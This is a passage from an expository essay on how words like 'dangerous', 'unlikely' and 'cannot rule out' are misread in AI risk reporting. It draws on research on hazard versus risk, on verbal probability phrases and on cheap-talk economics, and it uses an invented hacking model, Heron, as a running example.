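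But a short explanation may not be enough. Freudenstein and colleagues gave people brief texts about mobile phones, some written as hazard identification (can this cause harm?) and others as a full risk assessment. Most readers took the text for a risk assessment whichever version they saw, partly because the word "risk" appeared often even in the hazard version. These readers rated heavy phone use as significantly riskier than did those who read the text as hazard identification. It is unclear whether their interpretation made them more worried or their worry shaped their interpretation, because the researchers could control only which text people received.

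Jansen and colleagues got a different result in a study of chemicals. A large majority of their respondents agreed that exposure determines whether a chemical poses a risk, the distinction Wiedemann's respondents had missed. Yet a significant proportion also agreed that all chemical substances are equally harmful. In later interviews, people tended to sort chemicals into safe and dangerous and thought even low doses could do harm, but many also mentioned how much of a substance a person takes in and for how long. People may know that exposure matters but not apply this when a particular substance worries them.

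Professionals get the words wrong too. Fewer than a third of the food industry workers on one training course could correctly define "hazard" and "risk" before it began. The distinction is clear in English but much less clear in German, Dutch and Swedish, so a careful sentence about an AI hazard could lose its meaning in translation without anyone making an obvious mistake.

Scheer and colleagues (2014) held interviews and focus groups with 53 experts who knew the difference, drawn from German companies, public authorities, and environmental and consumer organisations. According to Maxim and colleagues' summary, the public authorities concentrated on the damage alone, while businesses tended to weigh it against the benefits. The environmental and consumer groups paid more attention to how people perceive a risk. Although the experts understood the words, they seemed at times to blur them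 for strategic reasons. This shows that teaching everyone the definitions would not end the confusion, though a qualitative study of 53 people in one country can't establish how common such blurring is.

This research is about food, chemicals, soil and phones, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork. The problem may be worse for AI. Most people have some idea of what a dose is, even if they don't apply it consistently. For a hacking model, the nearest equivalent to exposure depends on who has access, which safeguards are running and whether an attacker is interested in a particular target. A reader told that Heron "can break into pump controllers" probably doesn't know any of these, and could easily take the sentence as a forecast.

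### The processed-meat headlines

The best-known case of this confusion began in October 2015, when the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified processed meat such as bacon and ham as "carcinogenic to humans". This put it in Group 1, with tobacco smoking and asbestos. IARC's groups grade the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Similarly, a court may be equally sure that one defendant stole a bicycle and another committed murder without thinking the crimes equally serious.

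Many news reports treated the grade of evidence as a level of danger, and some headlines ranked processed meat alongside smoking as a cause of cancer. The two risks differ greatly in size. IARC's experts estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat every day raises the chance of colorectal cancer by about 18%. If 50 people in every 1,000 would otherwise get the disease at some point in their lives, an 18% increase would raise that number to 59. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, smoking makes a person 15 to 30 times as likely to get lung cancer.

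Two items in the same group can also have very different effects on public health. Estimates that the World Health Organization cited at the time attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat and about 1 million to tobacco. These totals depend on how many people smoke or eat processed meat, and how much, so they can't be used to compare the risk of one cigarette with that of one sausage.

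The reporters' mistake was partly understandable. According to *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology*, IARC's reviews identify hazards, and estimating the size of a risk is a separate task. But the title of the series they appeared in referred to the evaluation of "carcinogenic risks to humans" until IARC changed "risks" to "hazards". The article adds that the distinction between hazard and risk is not at all obvious, even among scientists from different disciplines.

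People can misread AI test results in the same way. Suppose Heron's developer repeats its experiment and the total goes from 8 successes in 10 attempts to 80 in 100. The evidence that Heron can break into the controller is now much stronger, because a lucky run is a less plausible explanation. But the estimated chance that a town loses its water may not have changed. The headline "New tests confirm danger" would be accurate about the evidence, but many readers would conclude that the danger had grown.

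### Dread and unfamiliarity

Even readers who know the hazard and its probability can disagree about how risky something is. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviews studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new or controllable they seemed. Most of the ratings fell along two dimensions, dread and the unknown. Dread covers a feeling of lost control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The unknown covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show their effects.

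These qualities help explain some large gaps between laypeople and experts. When Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. But the League members ranked X-rays 22nd and the experts ranked them 7th, so the laypeople were not simply more fearful. The experts' judgements closely followed estimates of annual deaths, while the laypeople's followed them only moderately.

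Expected-harm figures leave out whether people chose a risk and whether they benefit from it. Suppose ten people a year die skiing, and another ten die because they live downwind of a factory. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the skiers chose the danger and enjoyed the sport, while the factory's neighbours may have had no say and received none of the profit. Someone can accept that the death counts are equal and still reasonably call the factory the more serious risk.

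Some people make a serious argument that the influence of dread is an error. Governments have limited money, and if a ministry spends its budget preventing one frightening death when it could have prevented ten ordinary ones, nine more people die because of the public's feelings. Psychologists have also shown that fear can rest on poor evidence. Maxim and colleagues describe several biases in how people process information about risk, such as paying more attention to information that is easy to find and giving bad news more weight than good. A person who overestimates the number of deaths for these reasons is wrong about a fact, and better information ought to help.

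Others see a difference in values. They argue that people have good reasons to care about control, consent and fairness, and that counting only deaths is itself a choice about what matters. Researchers in science and technology studies, which examines how science and society affect each other, go further. They argue that the public often rejects an expert's calculation because it rests on assumptions about who should decide and who should bear the risk, not because the public is ignorant. Some social scientists even deny that objective risk exists. That seems too strong. Values affect whether we count deaths, years of life or lost livelihoods, but the number of people who died in a factory last year doesn't depend on anyone's culture.

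Ignorance is a poor general explanation for public worry about risks, including those of AI. In one case that Maxim and colleagues review, experts were more worried about polluted soil than the people living there. The residents heard the experts' assessment and accepted that there was a hazard, but did not believe that it put their health at risk. For AI, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a study in which people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier, though this is only a correlation.

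Both arguments can apply to one person. A resident near a waterworks might believe that Heron causes an outage every month, and the company could correct her with the figures. She might also know that the expected harm is only 15 person-days without water a year and still object, because nobody asked the town before the company released the model. More precise figures would not answer that objection. That doesn't mean her feelings should settle the policy. McDaniels, whom Maxim and colleagues also cite, argues that studies of perception describe what people think but cannot set priorities directly, because setting priorities takes more informed and structured judgement.

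Slovic's work predates today's AI systems and didn't measure how people feel about them, but advanced AI seems likely to score high on both dimensions. It is new, its workings are hard to observe, some experts warn that it could cause a catastrophe, and most of the people it may affect had no part in building it. If so, a developer that calls a risk "low" because the expected harm is small will sound evasive to many readers, even when the estimate is right.

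### Evidence on the wording of AI news

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, in which they used different terms for the same kind of decision-making system, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The choice of term changed how complex laypeople thought the system was and, in some cases, how much they trusted it. These terms name a kind of technology, so the results do not show how readers respond to a verdict such as "dangerous".

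Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which worried them more to begin with.

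This result bears on what Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument, the claim that talk of existential risk diverts attention from the harms AI already causes. They had found its premises weak for other reasons. For example, they saw no evidence that such talk had caused the rise in AI investment, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments add evidence that readers can worry about existential risk without worrying less about present harms. The experiments can't rule out distraction in other settings, such as parliaments with little time for legislation, or after years of alarming coverage.

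Other experiments have varied larger parts of the message. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) randomly assigned people briefing packets about either language models or recommendation systems, written in either humanlike or neutral terms. All the packets dealt with risk, so the experiment can isolate the effect of humanlike language but not the effect of calling software dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had AI experts each read one of four passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. The passages had different authors, arguments and levels of emotion, so any difference between the groups would be hard to trace to particular words.

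A brief search of preprints from 2024 onward found no experiment that gave all readers the same description of an AI system and varied only whether it was called "dangerous", though the search was not thorough enough to rule one out. For now, claims about how the word affects readers rest on studies of other words and other hazards.

There is better evidence about what readers encounter. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) sorted sentences in news coverage by the kind of situation they describe, such as something that may cause harm. It found that coverage became more focused on risk, or more alarmist, after ChatGPT's release. The researchers also read samples of the articles and judged that unexplained references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers", which leave readers to supply their own meaning, had become more frequent. This second finding rests on their reading, not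 a count.

The harms that journalists emphasise vary by country and political leaning. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on 31,252 English-language articles from the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to find articles that reported effects of AI and sort the negative effects into risk categories. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common overall, but made up a substantially smaller share of coverage in Israel and India than in the other four countries. Within the US, right-leaning outlets most often covered malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning outlets most often covered socioeconomic and environmental risks.

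The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because many were behind paywalls, so their results describe freely available news better than news in general. They also checked GPT-4o's judgements against their own on 300 articles and found that it had made some mistakes. Earlier studies of political differences had mixed results. One from 2018 found that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, but a later study of headlines about ChatGPT and AI found no strong polarisation.

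In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), the same three researchers analysed a larger sample of 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries. Of their six risk categories, societal risks received the most coverage, followed by legal and rights-related risks, while existential risks ranked fifth. Specialists who use "AI risk" mainly to mean the possible end of humanity are therefore referring to something most of the coverage is not about. Coverage also varied with the outlet's political leaning.

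These differences could affect how people understand a headline that describes a new model only as dangerous. Regular readers of right-leaning US news might think first of criminals and hostile states, while those of left-leaning news might think of lost jobs or the power that data centres use. This is plausible but still needs an experiment, because Allaham and colleagues studied articles and not their readers.

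## How readers turn "unlikely", "low risk" and "cannot rule out" into probabilities

Readers who know which harm a report is about still have to judge how likely it is, often from only a phrase. In 1951, US intelligence officials discovered that they had agreed on such a phrase while meaning different probabilities by it.

### Sherman Kent's "serious possibility"

In March of that year, US intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the text, what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

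In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled that he then asked his colleagues on the board the same question. Their estimates of the chance of an attack ranged from 20% to 80%, yet the members who gave those two figures had both approved the sentence. This was the twenty-ninth such estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had only seemed to agree on the others too.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem by making a chart of the odds each phrase stood for. Their first version covered 11 phrases, but its distinctions were finer than their evidence could justify, so they replaced it with one that had five levels of probability. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. Kent explained that an event his office called "unlikely" had about one chance in four of happening. He and Foster kept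 the bare word "possible" for important events whose chances analysts couldn't estimate at all. By that rule, "serious possibility" was a mistake, because adding "serious" hinted at how likely the event was.

The chart never became standard. Some colleagues laughed at it, and one said Kent was using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. Kent agreed with them that many readers would miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chose the word.

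For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Wark counted answers as a consensus if at least 70% of them fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one. "Unlikely" met this standard, since the most common answer was 20% and about four in five people chose between 10% and 30%. "Serious possibility" fell far short, with answers spread from roughly 25% to 95%. Policy officers generally chose lower numbers than analysts, as the chairman had in 1951, although "serious possibility" was an exception.

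Some phrases therefore convey probabilities much better than others. But even with "unlikely", one of the better ones, a fifth of these professionals interpreted it as a probability outside a range whose top is three times its bottom.

### Readings of climate and medical reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gives its likelihood phrases official ranges. "Very likely" means at least 90%, and "unlikely" means at most 33%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how laypeople understood such phrases, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, participants read in one test sentence that heat waves and heavy rain were very likely to become more frequent. Only a small minority put the probability above 90%, and the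 vast majority put it around 70%. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% thinks the forecast has a 30% chance of being wrong, when the panel meant at most 10%.

Translation may widen the gap between the IPCC's definitions and readers' interpretations. *Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that British interpretations differed somewhat from the IPCC's definitions, while Chinese interpretations differed much more and varied more from person to person. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors print a narrower range beside a phrase when their data justified one, such as "Likely (65%–75%)".

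The same problem occurs in medicine, where the errors can be much larger. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of laypeople, including 24 in which participants gave numerical estimates for verbal terms. The table compares some of its results with official definitions. The definitions of "rare" and "common" come from the European Commission's guidelines on the side effects of medicines, and the other two come from the IPCC.

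| Term | Average reading in health studies | Lowest and highest individual readings | Official meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0% and 80% | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0% and 85% | up to 33% |
| Common | 59% | 10% and 100% | 1% to 10% |
| Very likely | 84% | 20% and 100% | at least 90% |

The averages are better evidence than the extremes, which come from only four studies and can be set by a single odd answer. For rare side effects, the averages are still far from the official definition. If 10,000 people take a medicine with a "rare" side effect, the definition implies that between 1 and 10 of them will suffer it, while readers' average estimate of 10% implies 1,000. In two large studies with 1,053 participants in total, about 70% of people gave a figure outside the official range, and participants did worse with the terms for rarer events.

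People who say "10%" may not expect one patient in ten to fall ill. Many people are uncomfortable with numbers, and some may never think of answering 0.05%. But patients seem to want figures. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found on preferred formats, most people preferred a number, either alone or with a verbal label.

"Low risk" can also mean different probabilities to writers and readers. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes a health authority's scale on which a low risk is a probability below 0.01% and a high risk is anything above 1%. Students and even doctors thought "low risk" meant 5% to 10%. A doctor using the official scale could call a risk of 1 in 20,000 low, and a patient could take that to mean 1 in 20. The label can affect even people who have the exact number. In a study Teigen cites, people rated complications that happened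 to 2 in 1,000 patients as worse when the researchers called this a high risk than when they called it a low one.

### Personal scales, base rates and severity

Part of the variation arises because people attach different numbers to the same word. Teigen reports that these differences are wider than most people seem to realise, which helps explain why Kent's colleagues never asked one another what they meant. Institutions also define the terms differently. "Unlikely" covers 0% to 33% for the IPCC, 10% to 33% for the European Food Safety Authority and 10% to 40% for NATO. A 5% chance is therefore "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but the other two have stronger terms for it. A reader who knows that a scale includes "highly unlikely" may find a plain "unlikely" less reassuring than a reader who doesn't know this.

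Readers may also interpret a phrase according to how often they think such events normally happen (the base rate). "A slight chance of rain" probably suggests a higher number in Bergen than in the Sahara. Suppose an engineer and a resident both read in a report that criminals are unlikely to attack a particular waterworks with Heron, the invented hacking model. The engineer, who sees attempted break-ins every week, may settle on a higher number than the resident, who has never heard of one, even if both would give the same number for "unlikely" on its own.

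In 1990, Weber and Hilton studied the effects of base rate and severity with 85 undergraduates, but the health review doesn't estimate the effect of base rates separately. Wark found that the most common readings of several expressions changed by no more than 10 points when he put them in sentences from intelligence documents. This suggests that context doesn't always matter much, though he did not set out to compare common events with uncommon ones.

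The severity of an event could raise or lower the probability that readers infer. They might choose a lower number because they assume that very bad events are rare, or a higher one because they suspect the speaker of softening bad news. For example, a doctor who believes that a tumour is probably malignant may tell the patient only that it is possibly malignant. According to Teigen, patients often recognise such understatements, but people who take them literally can be misled.

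In the health review, severity had a small overall effect. People put a "rare" severe event at about 10% on average and a "rare" mild one at about 14%. For "common" events, the averages were 43% for severe and 50% for mild. Only three studies contributed to each of these averages, and the margins of error overlap, so severity explains little of the spread from 0% to 80%. Most of these patients were judging side effects and complications, so the results don't show how people would interpret the same words when the outcome is thousands of deaths.

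### "A chance that" and "doubtful that"

Two phrases can also suggest the same probability but lead people to different decisions. Saying that a treatment has "a chance" of working draws attention to success, while calling its success "doubtful" draws attention to failure. Psychologists call this difference directionality, and they can test for it by asking people to complete a sentence about, for example, a player in a match. People who finish "She has a chance of winning because..." tend to mention the player's strengths, but after "It is uncertain that she will win because..." they tend to mention her opponent's.

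Teigen describes an experiment that asked participants whether they would advise a patient to try a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all said yes when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain". Yet people took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. In a group that saw only numbers, 58% recommended the treatment.

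The participants' responses may have been rational. A doctor who chooses "some possibility" may be hinting that the treatment is worth trying, and a sensible patient would pay attention to the hint. Speakers also choose phrases according to how their estimates have changed. They typically call an outcome "probable" if their estimate has risen from 30% to 60%, and "not certain" if it has fallen from 90% to 60%. The choice of phrase therefore gives listeners information that the number alone would not.

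A reporter who changes "misuse is unlikely" to "there is some chance of misuse" may keep the probability roughly the same but reverse the advice readers take from it. Numbers don't completely solve this problem. A 40% chance that a glacier will shrink to half its size is both "over 30%" and "under 50%", but people who heard "over 30%" mostly gave reasons why the glacier would melt, while those who heard "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow down.

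### "Can" and the extreme outcome

Descriptions of what AI systems do often use the word "can", which people may apply to rare outcomes. Teigen and his colleagues told people that 100 batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, then asked how long such a battery *can* last. People typically answered 3.5 hours, although as few as 5% to 10% of the batteries lasted that long. When asked how long a battery *will* last, they typically chose 1.5 hours. They seem to have used "can" for the longest time any battery lasted and "will" for the time that every battery reached.

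People also use "unlikely" for outcomes outside the expected range. If experts expect the sea to rise by 50 to 90 centimetres, people give 1 metre as an example of an "improbable" rise. The chance of a result outside the range is close to zero, whereas official scales typically put "unlikely" and "improbable" at 15% to 30%. The same person can use either meaning, depending on how the question is asked.

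Suppose Heron breaks into the pump controller in 4 minutes on its best attempt and takes 3 hours on a typical one. "Heron can break in within 4 minutes" is true, and people who understand "can" as Teigen's participants did will know that 4 minutes is its fastest time. Others may assume that it usually takes 4 minutes, and they can't check because the sentence doesn't give the range.

The effect of "can" may not carry over to real warnings. In 2016 the European Union changed the label on snus, a moist snuff placed in the mouth, from "can damage your health" to "damages your health". Teigen's earlier work implied that this change would make the damage seem more likely but less severe. Nilsen, Friborg and colleagues, including Teigen, tested this prediction in Norway in *Textual health warning labels on snus (Swedish moist snuff)* (2018).

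In the first experiment, 196 people each read one of four labels, only one of which left out "can". Ratings of severity and likelihood did not differ significantly between that label and the others, and the slight difference in severity was opposite to what the theory predicted. Only a combined score for risk after ten years of use was significantly higher without "can", at 4.9 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale. A second experiment with 423 people used a more general measure of risk and found no difference.

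These results count against a large effect on warning labels, but they can't exclude a small one. Nilsen and colleagues calculated that their second experiment had only a 17% chance of detecting an effect of the size they considered. The tasks were also very different. The battery question asked people to pick a value from a given range, while the label gave no range and concerned a product that many participants already had opinions about. For news about AI, the safer conclusion is that "can" leaves readers unsure whether a result was typical. There isn't good evidence that the word by itself makes them more or less afraid.

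### Likelihood phrases in AI risk reports

The experiments so far tested phrases about medicines, weather, batteries and tobacco, so what follows about readers of AI reports is inference. AI companies do use such phrases. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave no numerical probabilities with its overall ratings of catastrophic risk, but it qualified the ratings in different ways.

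It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, with its safeguards in place, as "very low but not negligible". People who read "low risk" as they would in medicine will think of a few per cent, which would be an extraordinarily high chance of a catastrophe. Others will assume that nobody would release a model with odds like that, and will think of one in a million. "Not negligible" doesn't settle which is meant, because whether a probability is worth worrying about depends on what is at stake. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing an umbrella is negligible, but the same chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to 10 expected deaths, and few governments would ignore it. "Very low" may also reassure one reader while "not negligible" worries another.

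Anthropic wrote that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would remain "low (with substantial uncertainty)" even if it released the model to everyone. "Low" is an estimate, and the words in brackets describe how much confidence to place in it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference with a coin that someone has tossed and covered. The chance of heads is one half, but anyone who suspects that the coin came from a trickster has reason to doubt that figure.

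That doubt can change the estimate itself. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that she has misunderstood the danger and the true figure is 1 in 20. Her overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by how much she believes each:

$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.05 \approx 0.005$$

This is about 1 in 200, some 50 times the figure she considers most likely. A summary that keeps "low" and drops "with substantial uncertainty" may therefore leave out most of the risk. Readers also can't tell from the phrase whether the writer has already included the doubt in "low" or expects them to add it.

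Anthropic called the risk from models that act in ways their developer did not intend "very low, but higher than for previous models". This would be true of a rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, or from 1% to 2%. Readers learn that the risk rose but not by how much, and reporters could accurately write either "AI risk very low" or "AI risk rising".

"Cannot rule out" is harder still to turn into a probability, because on its face it describes only a gap in the evidence. The tests that someone has run do not exclude a possibility. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) lists "inconclusive assessment" separately from precise and approximate probabilities. Kent wanted analysts to use the bare word "possible" in the same way.

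Suppose Heron's developer also tests the model on a newer pump controller and it fails in all 3 attempts. If the attempts are independent and Heron has the same chance each time, the results are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 failures in 300 attempts, that upper limit would be about 1%. The company could truthfully write "we cannot rule out that Heron can break into the newer controller" in both cases, although after 3 attempts it has barely tested this, and after 300 the statement is true mostly because no number of failed attempts can prove that success is impossible.

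Readers can easily take "cannot rule out" for a forecast, because in everyday speech people seldom say they can't rule something out unless they think it might well happen. But the US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that it used "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely or even remote event whose consequences made it worth mentioning. One reader may therefore take the phrase as a warning that something is coming, another as a sign that the chance is remote, and a third as an admission that nobody knows. Teigen cites "it cannot be ruled out" among the phrases too indeterminate to be useful.

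An AI developer may also say it "cannot rule out" a capability rather than a harm, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability the company defines. A reader who turns that into "a serious chance of a devastating cyberattack" has treated missing evidence as a probability, and has also assumed that someone will do what the model might make possible.

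### When the difference changes a decision

Whether any of this matters depends on what people do with the number they have in mind. Suppose a water utility could replace its old pump controller for $10,000, and an attack on the old one would cost it $100,000. A security report says that an attack in the coming year is "unlikely". If the new controller would completely prevent the loss, and the utility cares only about its average costs, replacement pays when the probability $p$ of an attack satisfies

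$$p \times 100{,}000 > 10{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 10\%$$

One manager reads "unlikely" as 5%. She expects to lose $5,000 on average if she does nothing, so she keeps the old controller. Another reads it as 20%, expects to lose $20,000, and buys the new one. Both have read the report and done the arithmetic correctly. If the true probability is 5%, the manager who bought the new controller has spent $5,000 more than the protection was worth. If it is 20%, the manager who kept the old one is $10,000 worse off on average.

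An official scale might not help the two managers. The IPCC's range for "unlikely" runs from 0% to 33%, which includes both their figures. The European Food Safety Authority's range starts at 10%, the probability at which replacement becomes worthwhile. A manager who knew the writer was using that scale would almost certainly replace the controller.

The same disagreement would not matter at some other prices. Both managers would buy a $500 controller, which is worth buying at any probability above 0.5%, and neither would buy a $50,000 one, which is worth buying only above 50%. A vague phrase causes trouble when the break-even probability, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents, falls between the probabilities that different readers take the phrase to mean. For catastrophes, the break-even probability can be very small. A $10 million safeguard against a $10 billion loss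 is worth buying above 0.1%, and one official could easily read "very low" as 0.01% while another reads it as 1%.

If the managers had read only that the company "cannot rule out" an attack, they would have no probability to use. Suppose they thought 5% and 20% were equally plausible. The average is 12.5%, so they should spend the $10,000. But if they could find out which figure was right by investigating, they would keep the old controller in the 5% case, at an expected loss of $5,000, and replace it only in the 20% case. Their average cost would fall to $7,500, so the investigation is worth up to $2,500. A manager who mistook "cannot rule out" for a forecast of 20% would buy the new controller immediately and see no reason to investigate.

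## Why companies and reporters use vague risk words

Both water managers could have made the right decision if the security report had given them a reliable probability. Sometimes the writer doesn't have one. But people also write "unlikely" or "dangerous" when they know much more than that, partly because readers would have no reason to believe a more exact claim.

### Costless messages from a biased speaker

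In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied a speaker who knows something a listener doesn't. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call the message "cheap talk" if it takes no money or effort to send and the listener can't check it. Crawford and Sobel showed that when the two want different decisions, the speaker can credibly reveal only a range in which the truth lies. The message can convey more when their interests are closer.

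Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, sets out the standard case, which can be applied to Heron. Suppose Heron's company knows how dangerous Heron is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the government knows only that every level is equally likely. The government wants its precautions $a$ to match the true level $\theta$. The company wants them to be 0.1 higher, perhaps because strict rules would burden smaller rivals, and the government knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the precautions it gets and the ones it wanted:

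$$L_{\text{government}} = (a-\theta)^2, \qquad L_{\text{company}} = (a-\theta-0.1)^2$$

Exact reports can't work here. If the government believed them, a company with a true level of 0.4 would report 0.5 to get the response it wants. The government would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would then report 0.6, and so on.

Two rough messages, "low" and "high", can work, because exaggerating now means a big jump in the government's response. Suppose the company says "low" when the true level is below some cutoff $t$ and "high" when it is above. The government's best response is the middle of each range, $t/2$ or $(1+t)/2$. At the cutoff, the company must have no preference between the two, so the response it wants, $t+0.1$, has to lie halfway between them:

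$$t+0.1=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2}+\frac{1+t}{2}\right), \quad \text{so} \quad t=0.3$$

The government therefore responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A company whose true level is 0.2 wants a response of 0.3, but it says "low" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

A third message would not work. The same reasoning about cutoffs requires each range to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. The three widths, $w$, $w+0.4$ and $w+0.8$, would have to add up to 1, which makes $w$ negative. According to *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), three messages need a bias below 1/12 and two need a bias below 1/4. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the company's messages convey no information. The company would always want to say "high", so the government ignores it and responds with 0.5.

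In this example, "high" covers 70% of the scale and "low" only 30%, so the government learns more from "low" than from "high" when it knows the company has an interest in exaggerating. If the company instead wanted precautions 0.1 below the true level, the cutoff would move to 0.7 and the government would respond to "high" with 0.85. Two readers could therefore draw different conclusions from the same warning because one thinks AI companies hype their products and the other thinks they play down the risks.

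The vagueness also hurts the company. Its average loss is about 0.041 with two messages, but would be only 0.01 if it could prove the exact level. The company is vague because it can't make a precise statement believable, even though both sides would prefer one.

### How AI announcements differ from cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel's theory has one speaker and one listener, who knows how biased the speaker is. An AI company addresses investors, customers and regulators in the same announcement, and none of them knows the company's exact bias. The company may want to impress investors and keep regulators calm.

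Readers can also check some of what a company writes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with theories of verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. AI announcements contain both kinds of statement. If Heron's company invented its score of 8 out of 10, a tester with access to Heron could expose it, and the company might face lawsuits. The theory of cheap talk therefore fits test results less well than it fits adjectives like "dangerous", which no test could show to be false.

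*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who play this game in laboratories reveal less as their interests diverge, as the theory predicts, but often reveal more than it allows. When the researchers gave language models the speaker's role, the models generally announced the true level plus their bias. A listener who knew the bias could subtract it, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. Conflicting interests can explain why vague claims persist, but these results suggest that such conflicts don't account for all the vagueness in real announcements.

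### Other reasons for vague wording

Vague claims are hard to prove wrong. If Heron's company writes that an attack this year is "a real possibility", nobody can show that the claim was false, whether or not an attack happens. The prediction "We expect at least two attacks on waterworks by December" could turn out to be wrong.

A vague word also lets a speaker make a strong claim and then defend a weak one. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005) named this pattern after the motte-and-bailey castle, whose owners lived on pleasant land, the bailey, and retreated to a stone tower, the motte, when attacked. For example, a politician might call Heron dangerous and let his audience think that towns will soon lose their water. If an engineer objects, the politician can reply that he only meant Heron could do harm under some conditions, which nobody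 disputes, and then return to the stronger claim once the engineer has left. A company can do the same with "safe" by letting customers believe that Heron won't hurt anyone, then telling critics that the word meant Heron had passed the company's tests.

The politician's return to the strong claim matters because, if he had kept to the weaker one, he would simply have corrected himself. In a later post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Shackel added that different people can supply the strong and weak versions if they profess the same doctrine. An AI company and a headline writer usually don't. If a newspaper turns a company's careful statement into "too dangerous to release", the company is not retreating when it points to its original text, unless it had encouraged the stronger reading.

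On average, people would rather give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers, a pattern that *Verbal versus numerical probabilities* (Erev and Cohen, 1990) calls a "preference paradox". Words take less effort to produce and convey advice better. In experiments by Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers did the opposite. A company that mainly wants customers to install an update may sensibly write "serious risk".

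It is less clear that words protect a forecaster's reputation. Collins and Mandel found that when an event forecast as improbable happened, forecasters who had given numbers were more credible than those who had used words. Those who had used words were more credible when the improbable event didn't happen. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

Reporters also have little space. A ten-word headline has room for a verdict but not for the safeguards, the time period and the comparison. But lack of space doesn't explain every case. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* is 35 words long, enough to mention a debate, but it describes staff at OpenAI and Anthropic as worried that unreleased models "are too powerful to release". The article reports debates about whether to release them.

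Finally, some vague wording reflects real uncertainty. Heron's company has run only three tests on the newer controller, so it doesn't know the success rate. Van der Bles and colleagues describe what can happen when writers remove such doubts. In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons to support its policy. After the invasion, investigators found no active weapons of mass destruction. An official review found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the dossier had removed or obscured the uncertainty expressed in the original intelligence assessments.

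Many scientists and officials worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent, although van der Bles and colleagues found some evidence that it need not put readers off. A vague adjective is a poor way to admit uncertainty, because someone who knows the success rate but would rather not publish it could also write "potentially dangerous". It is honest and more exact to write "We have run three tests and don't know the success rate".

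### The charge that warnings are marketing

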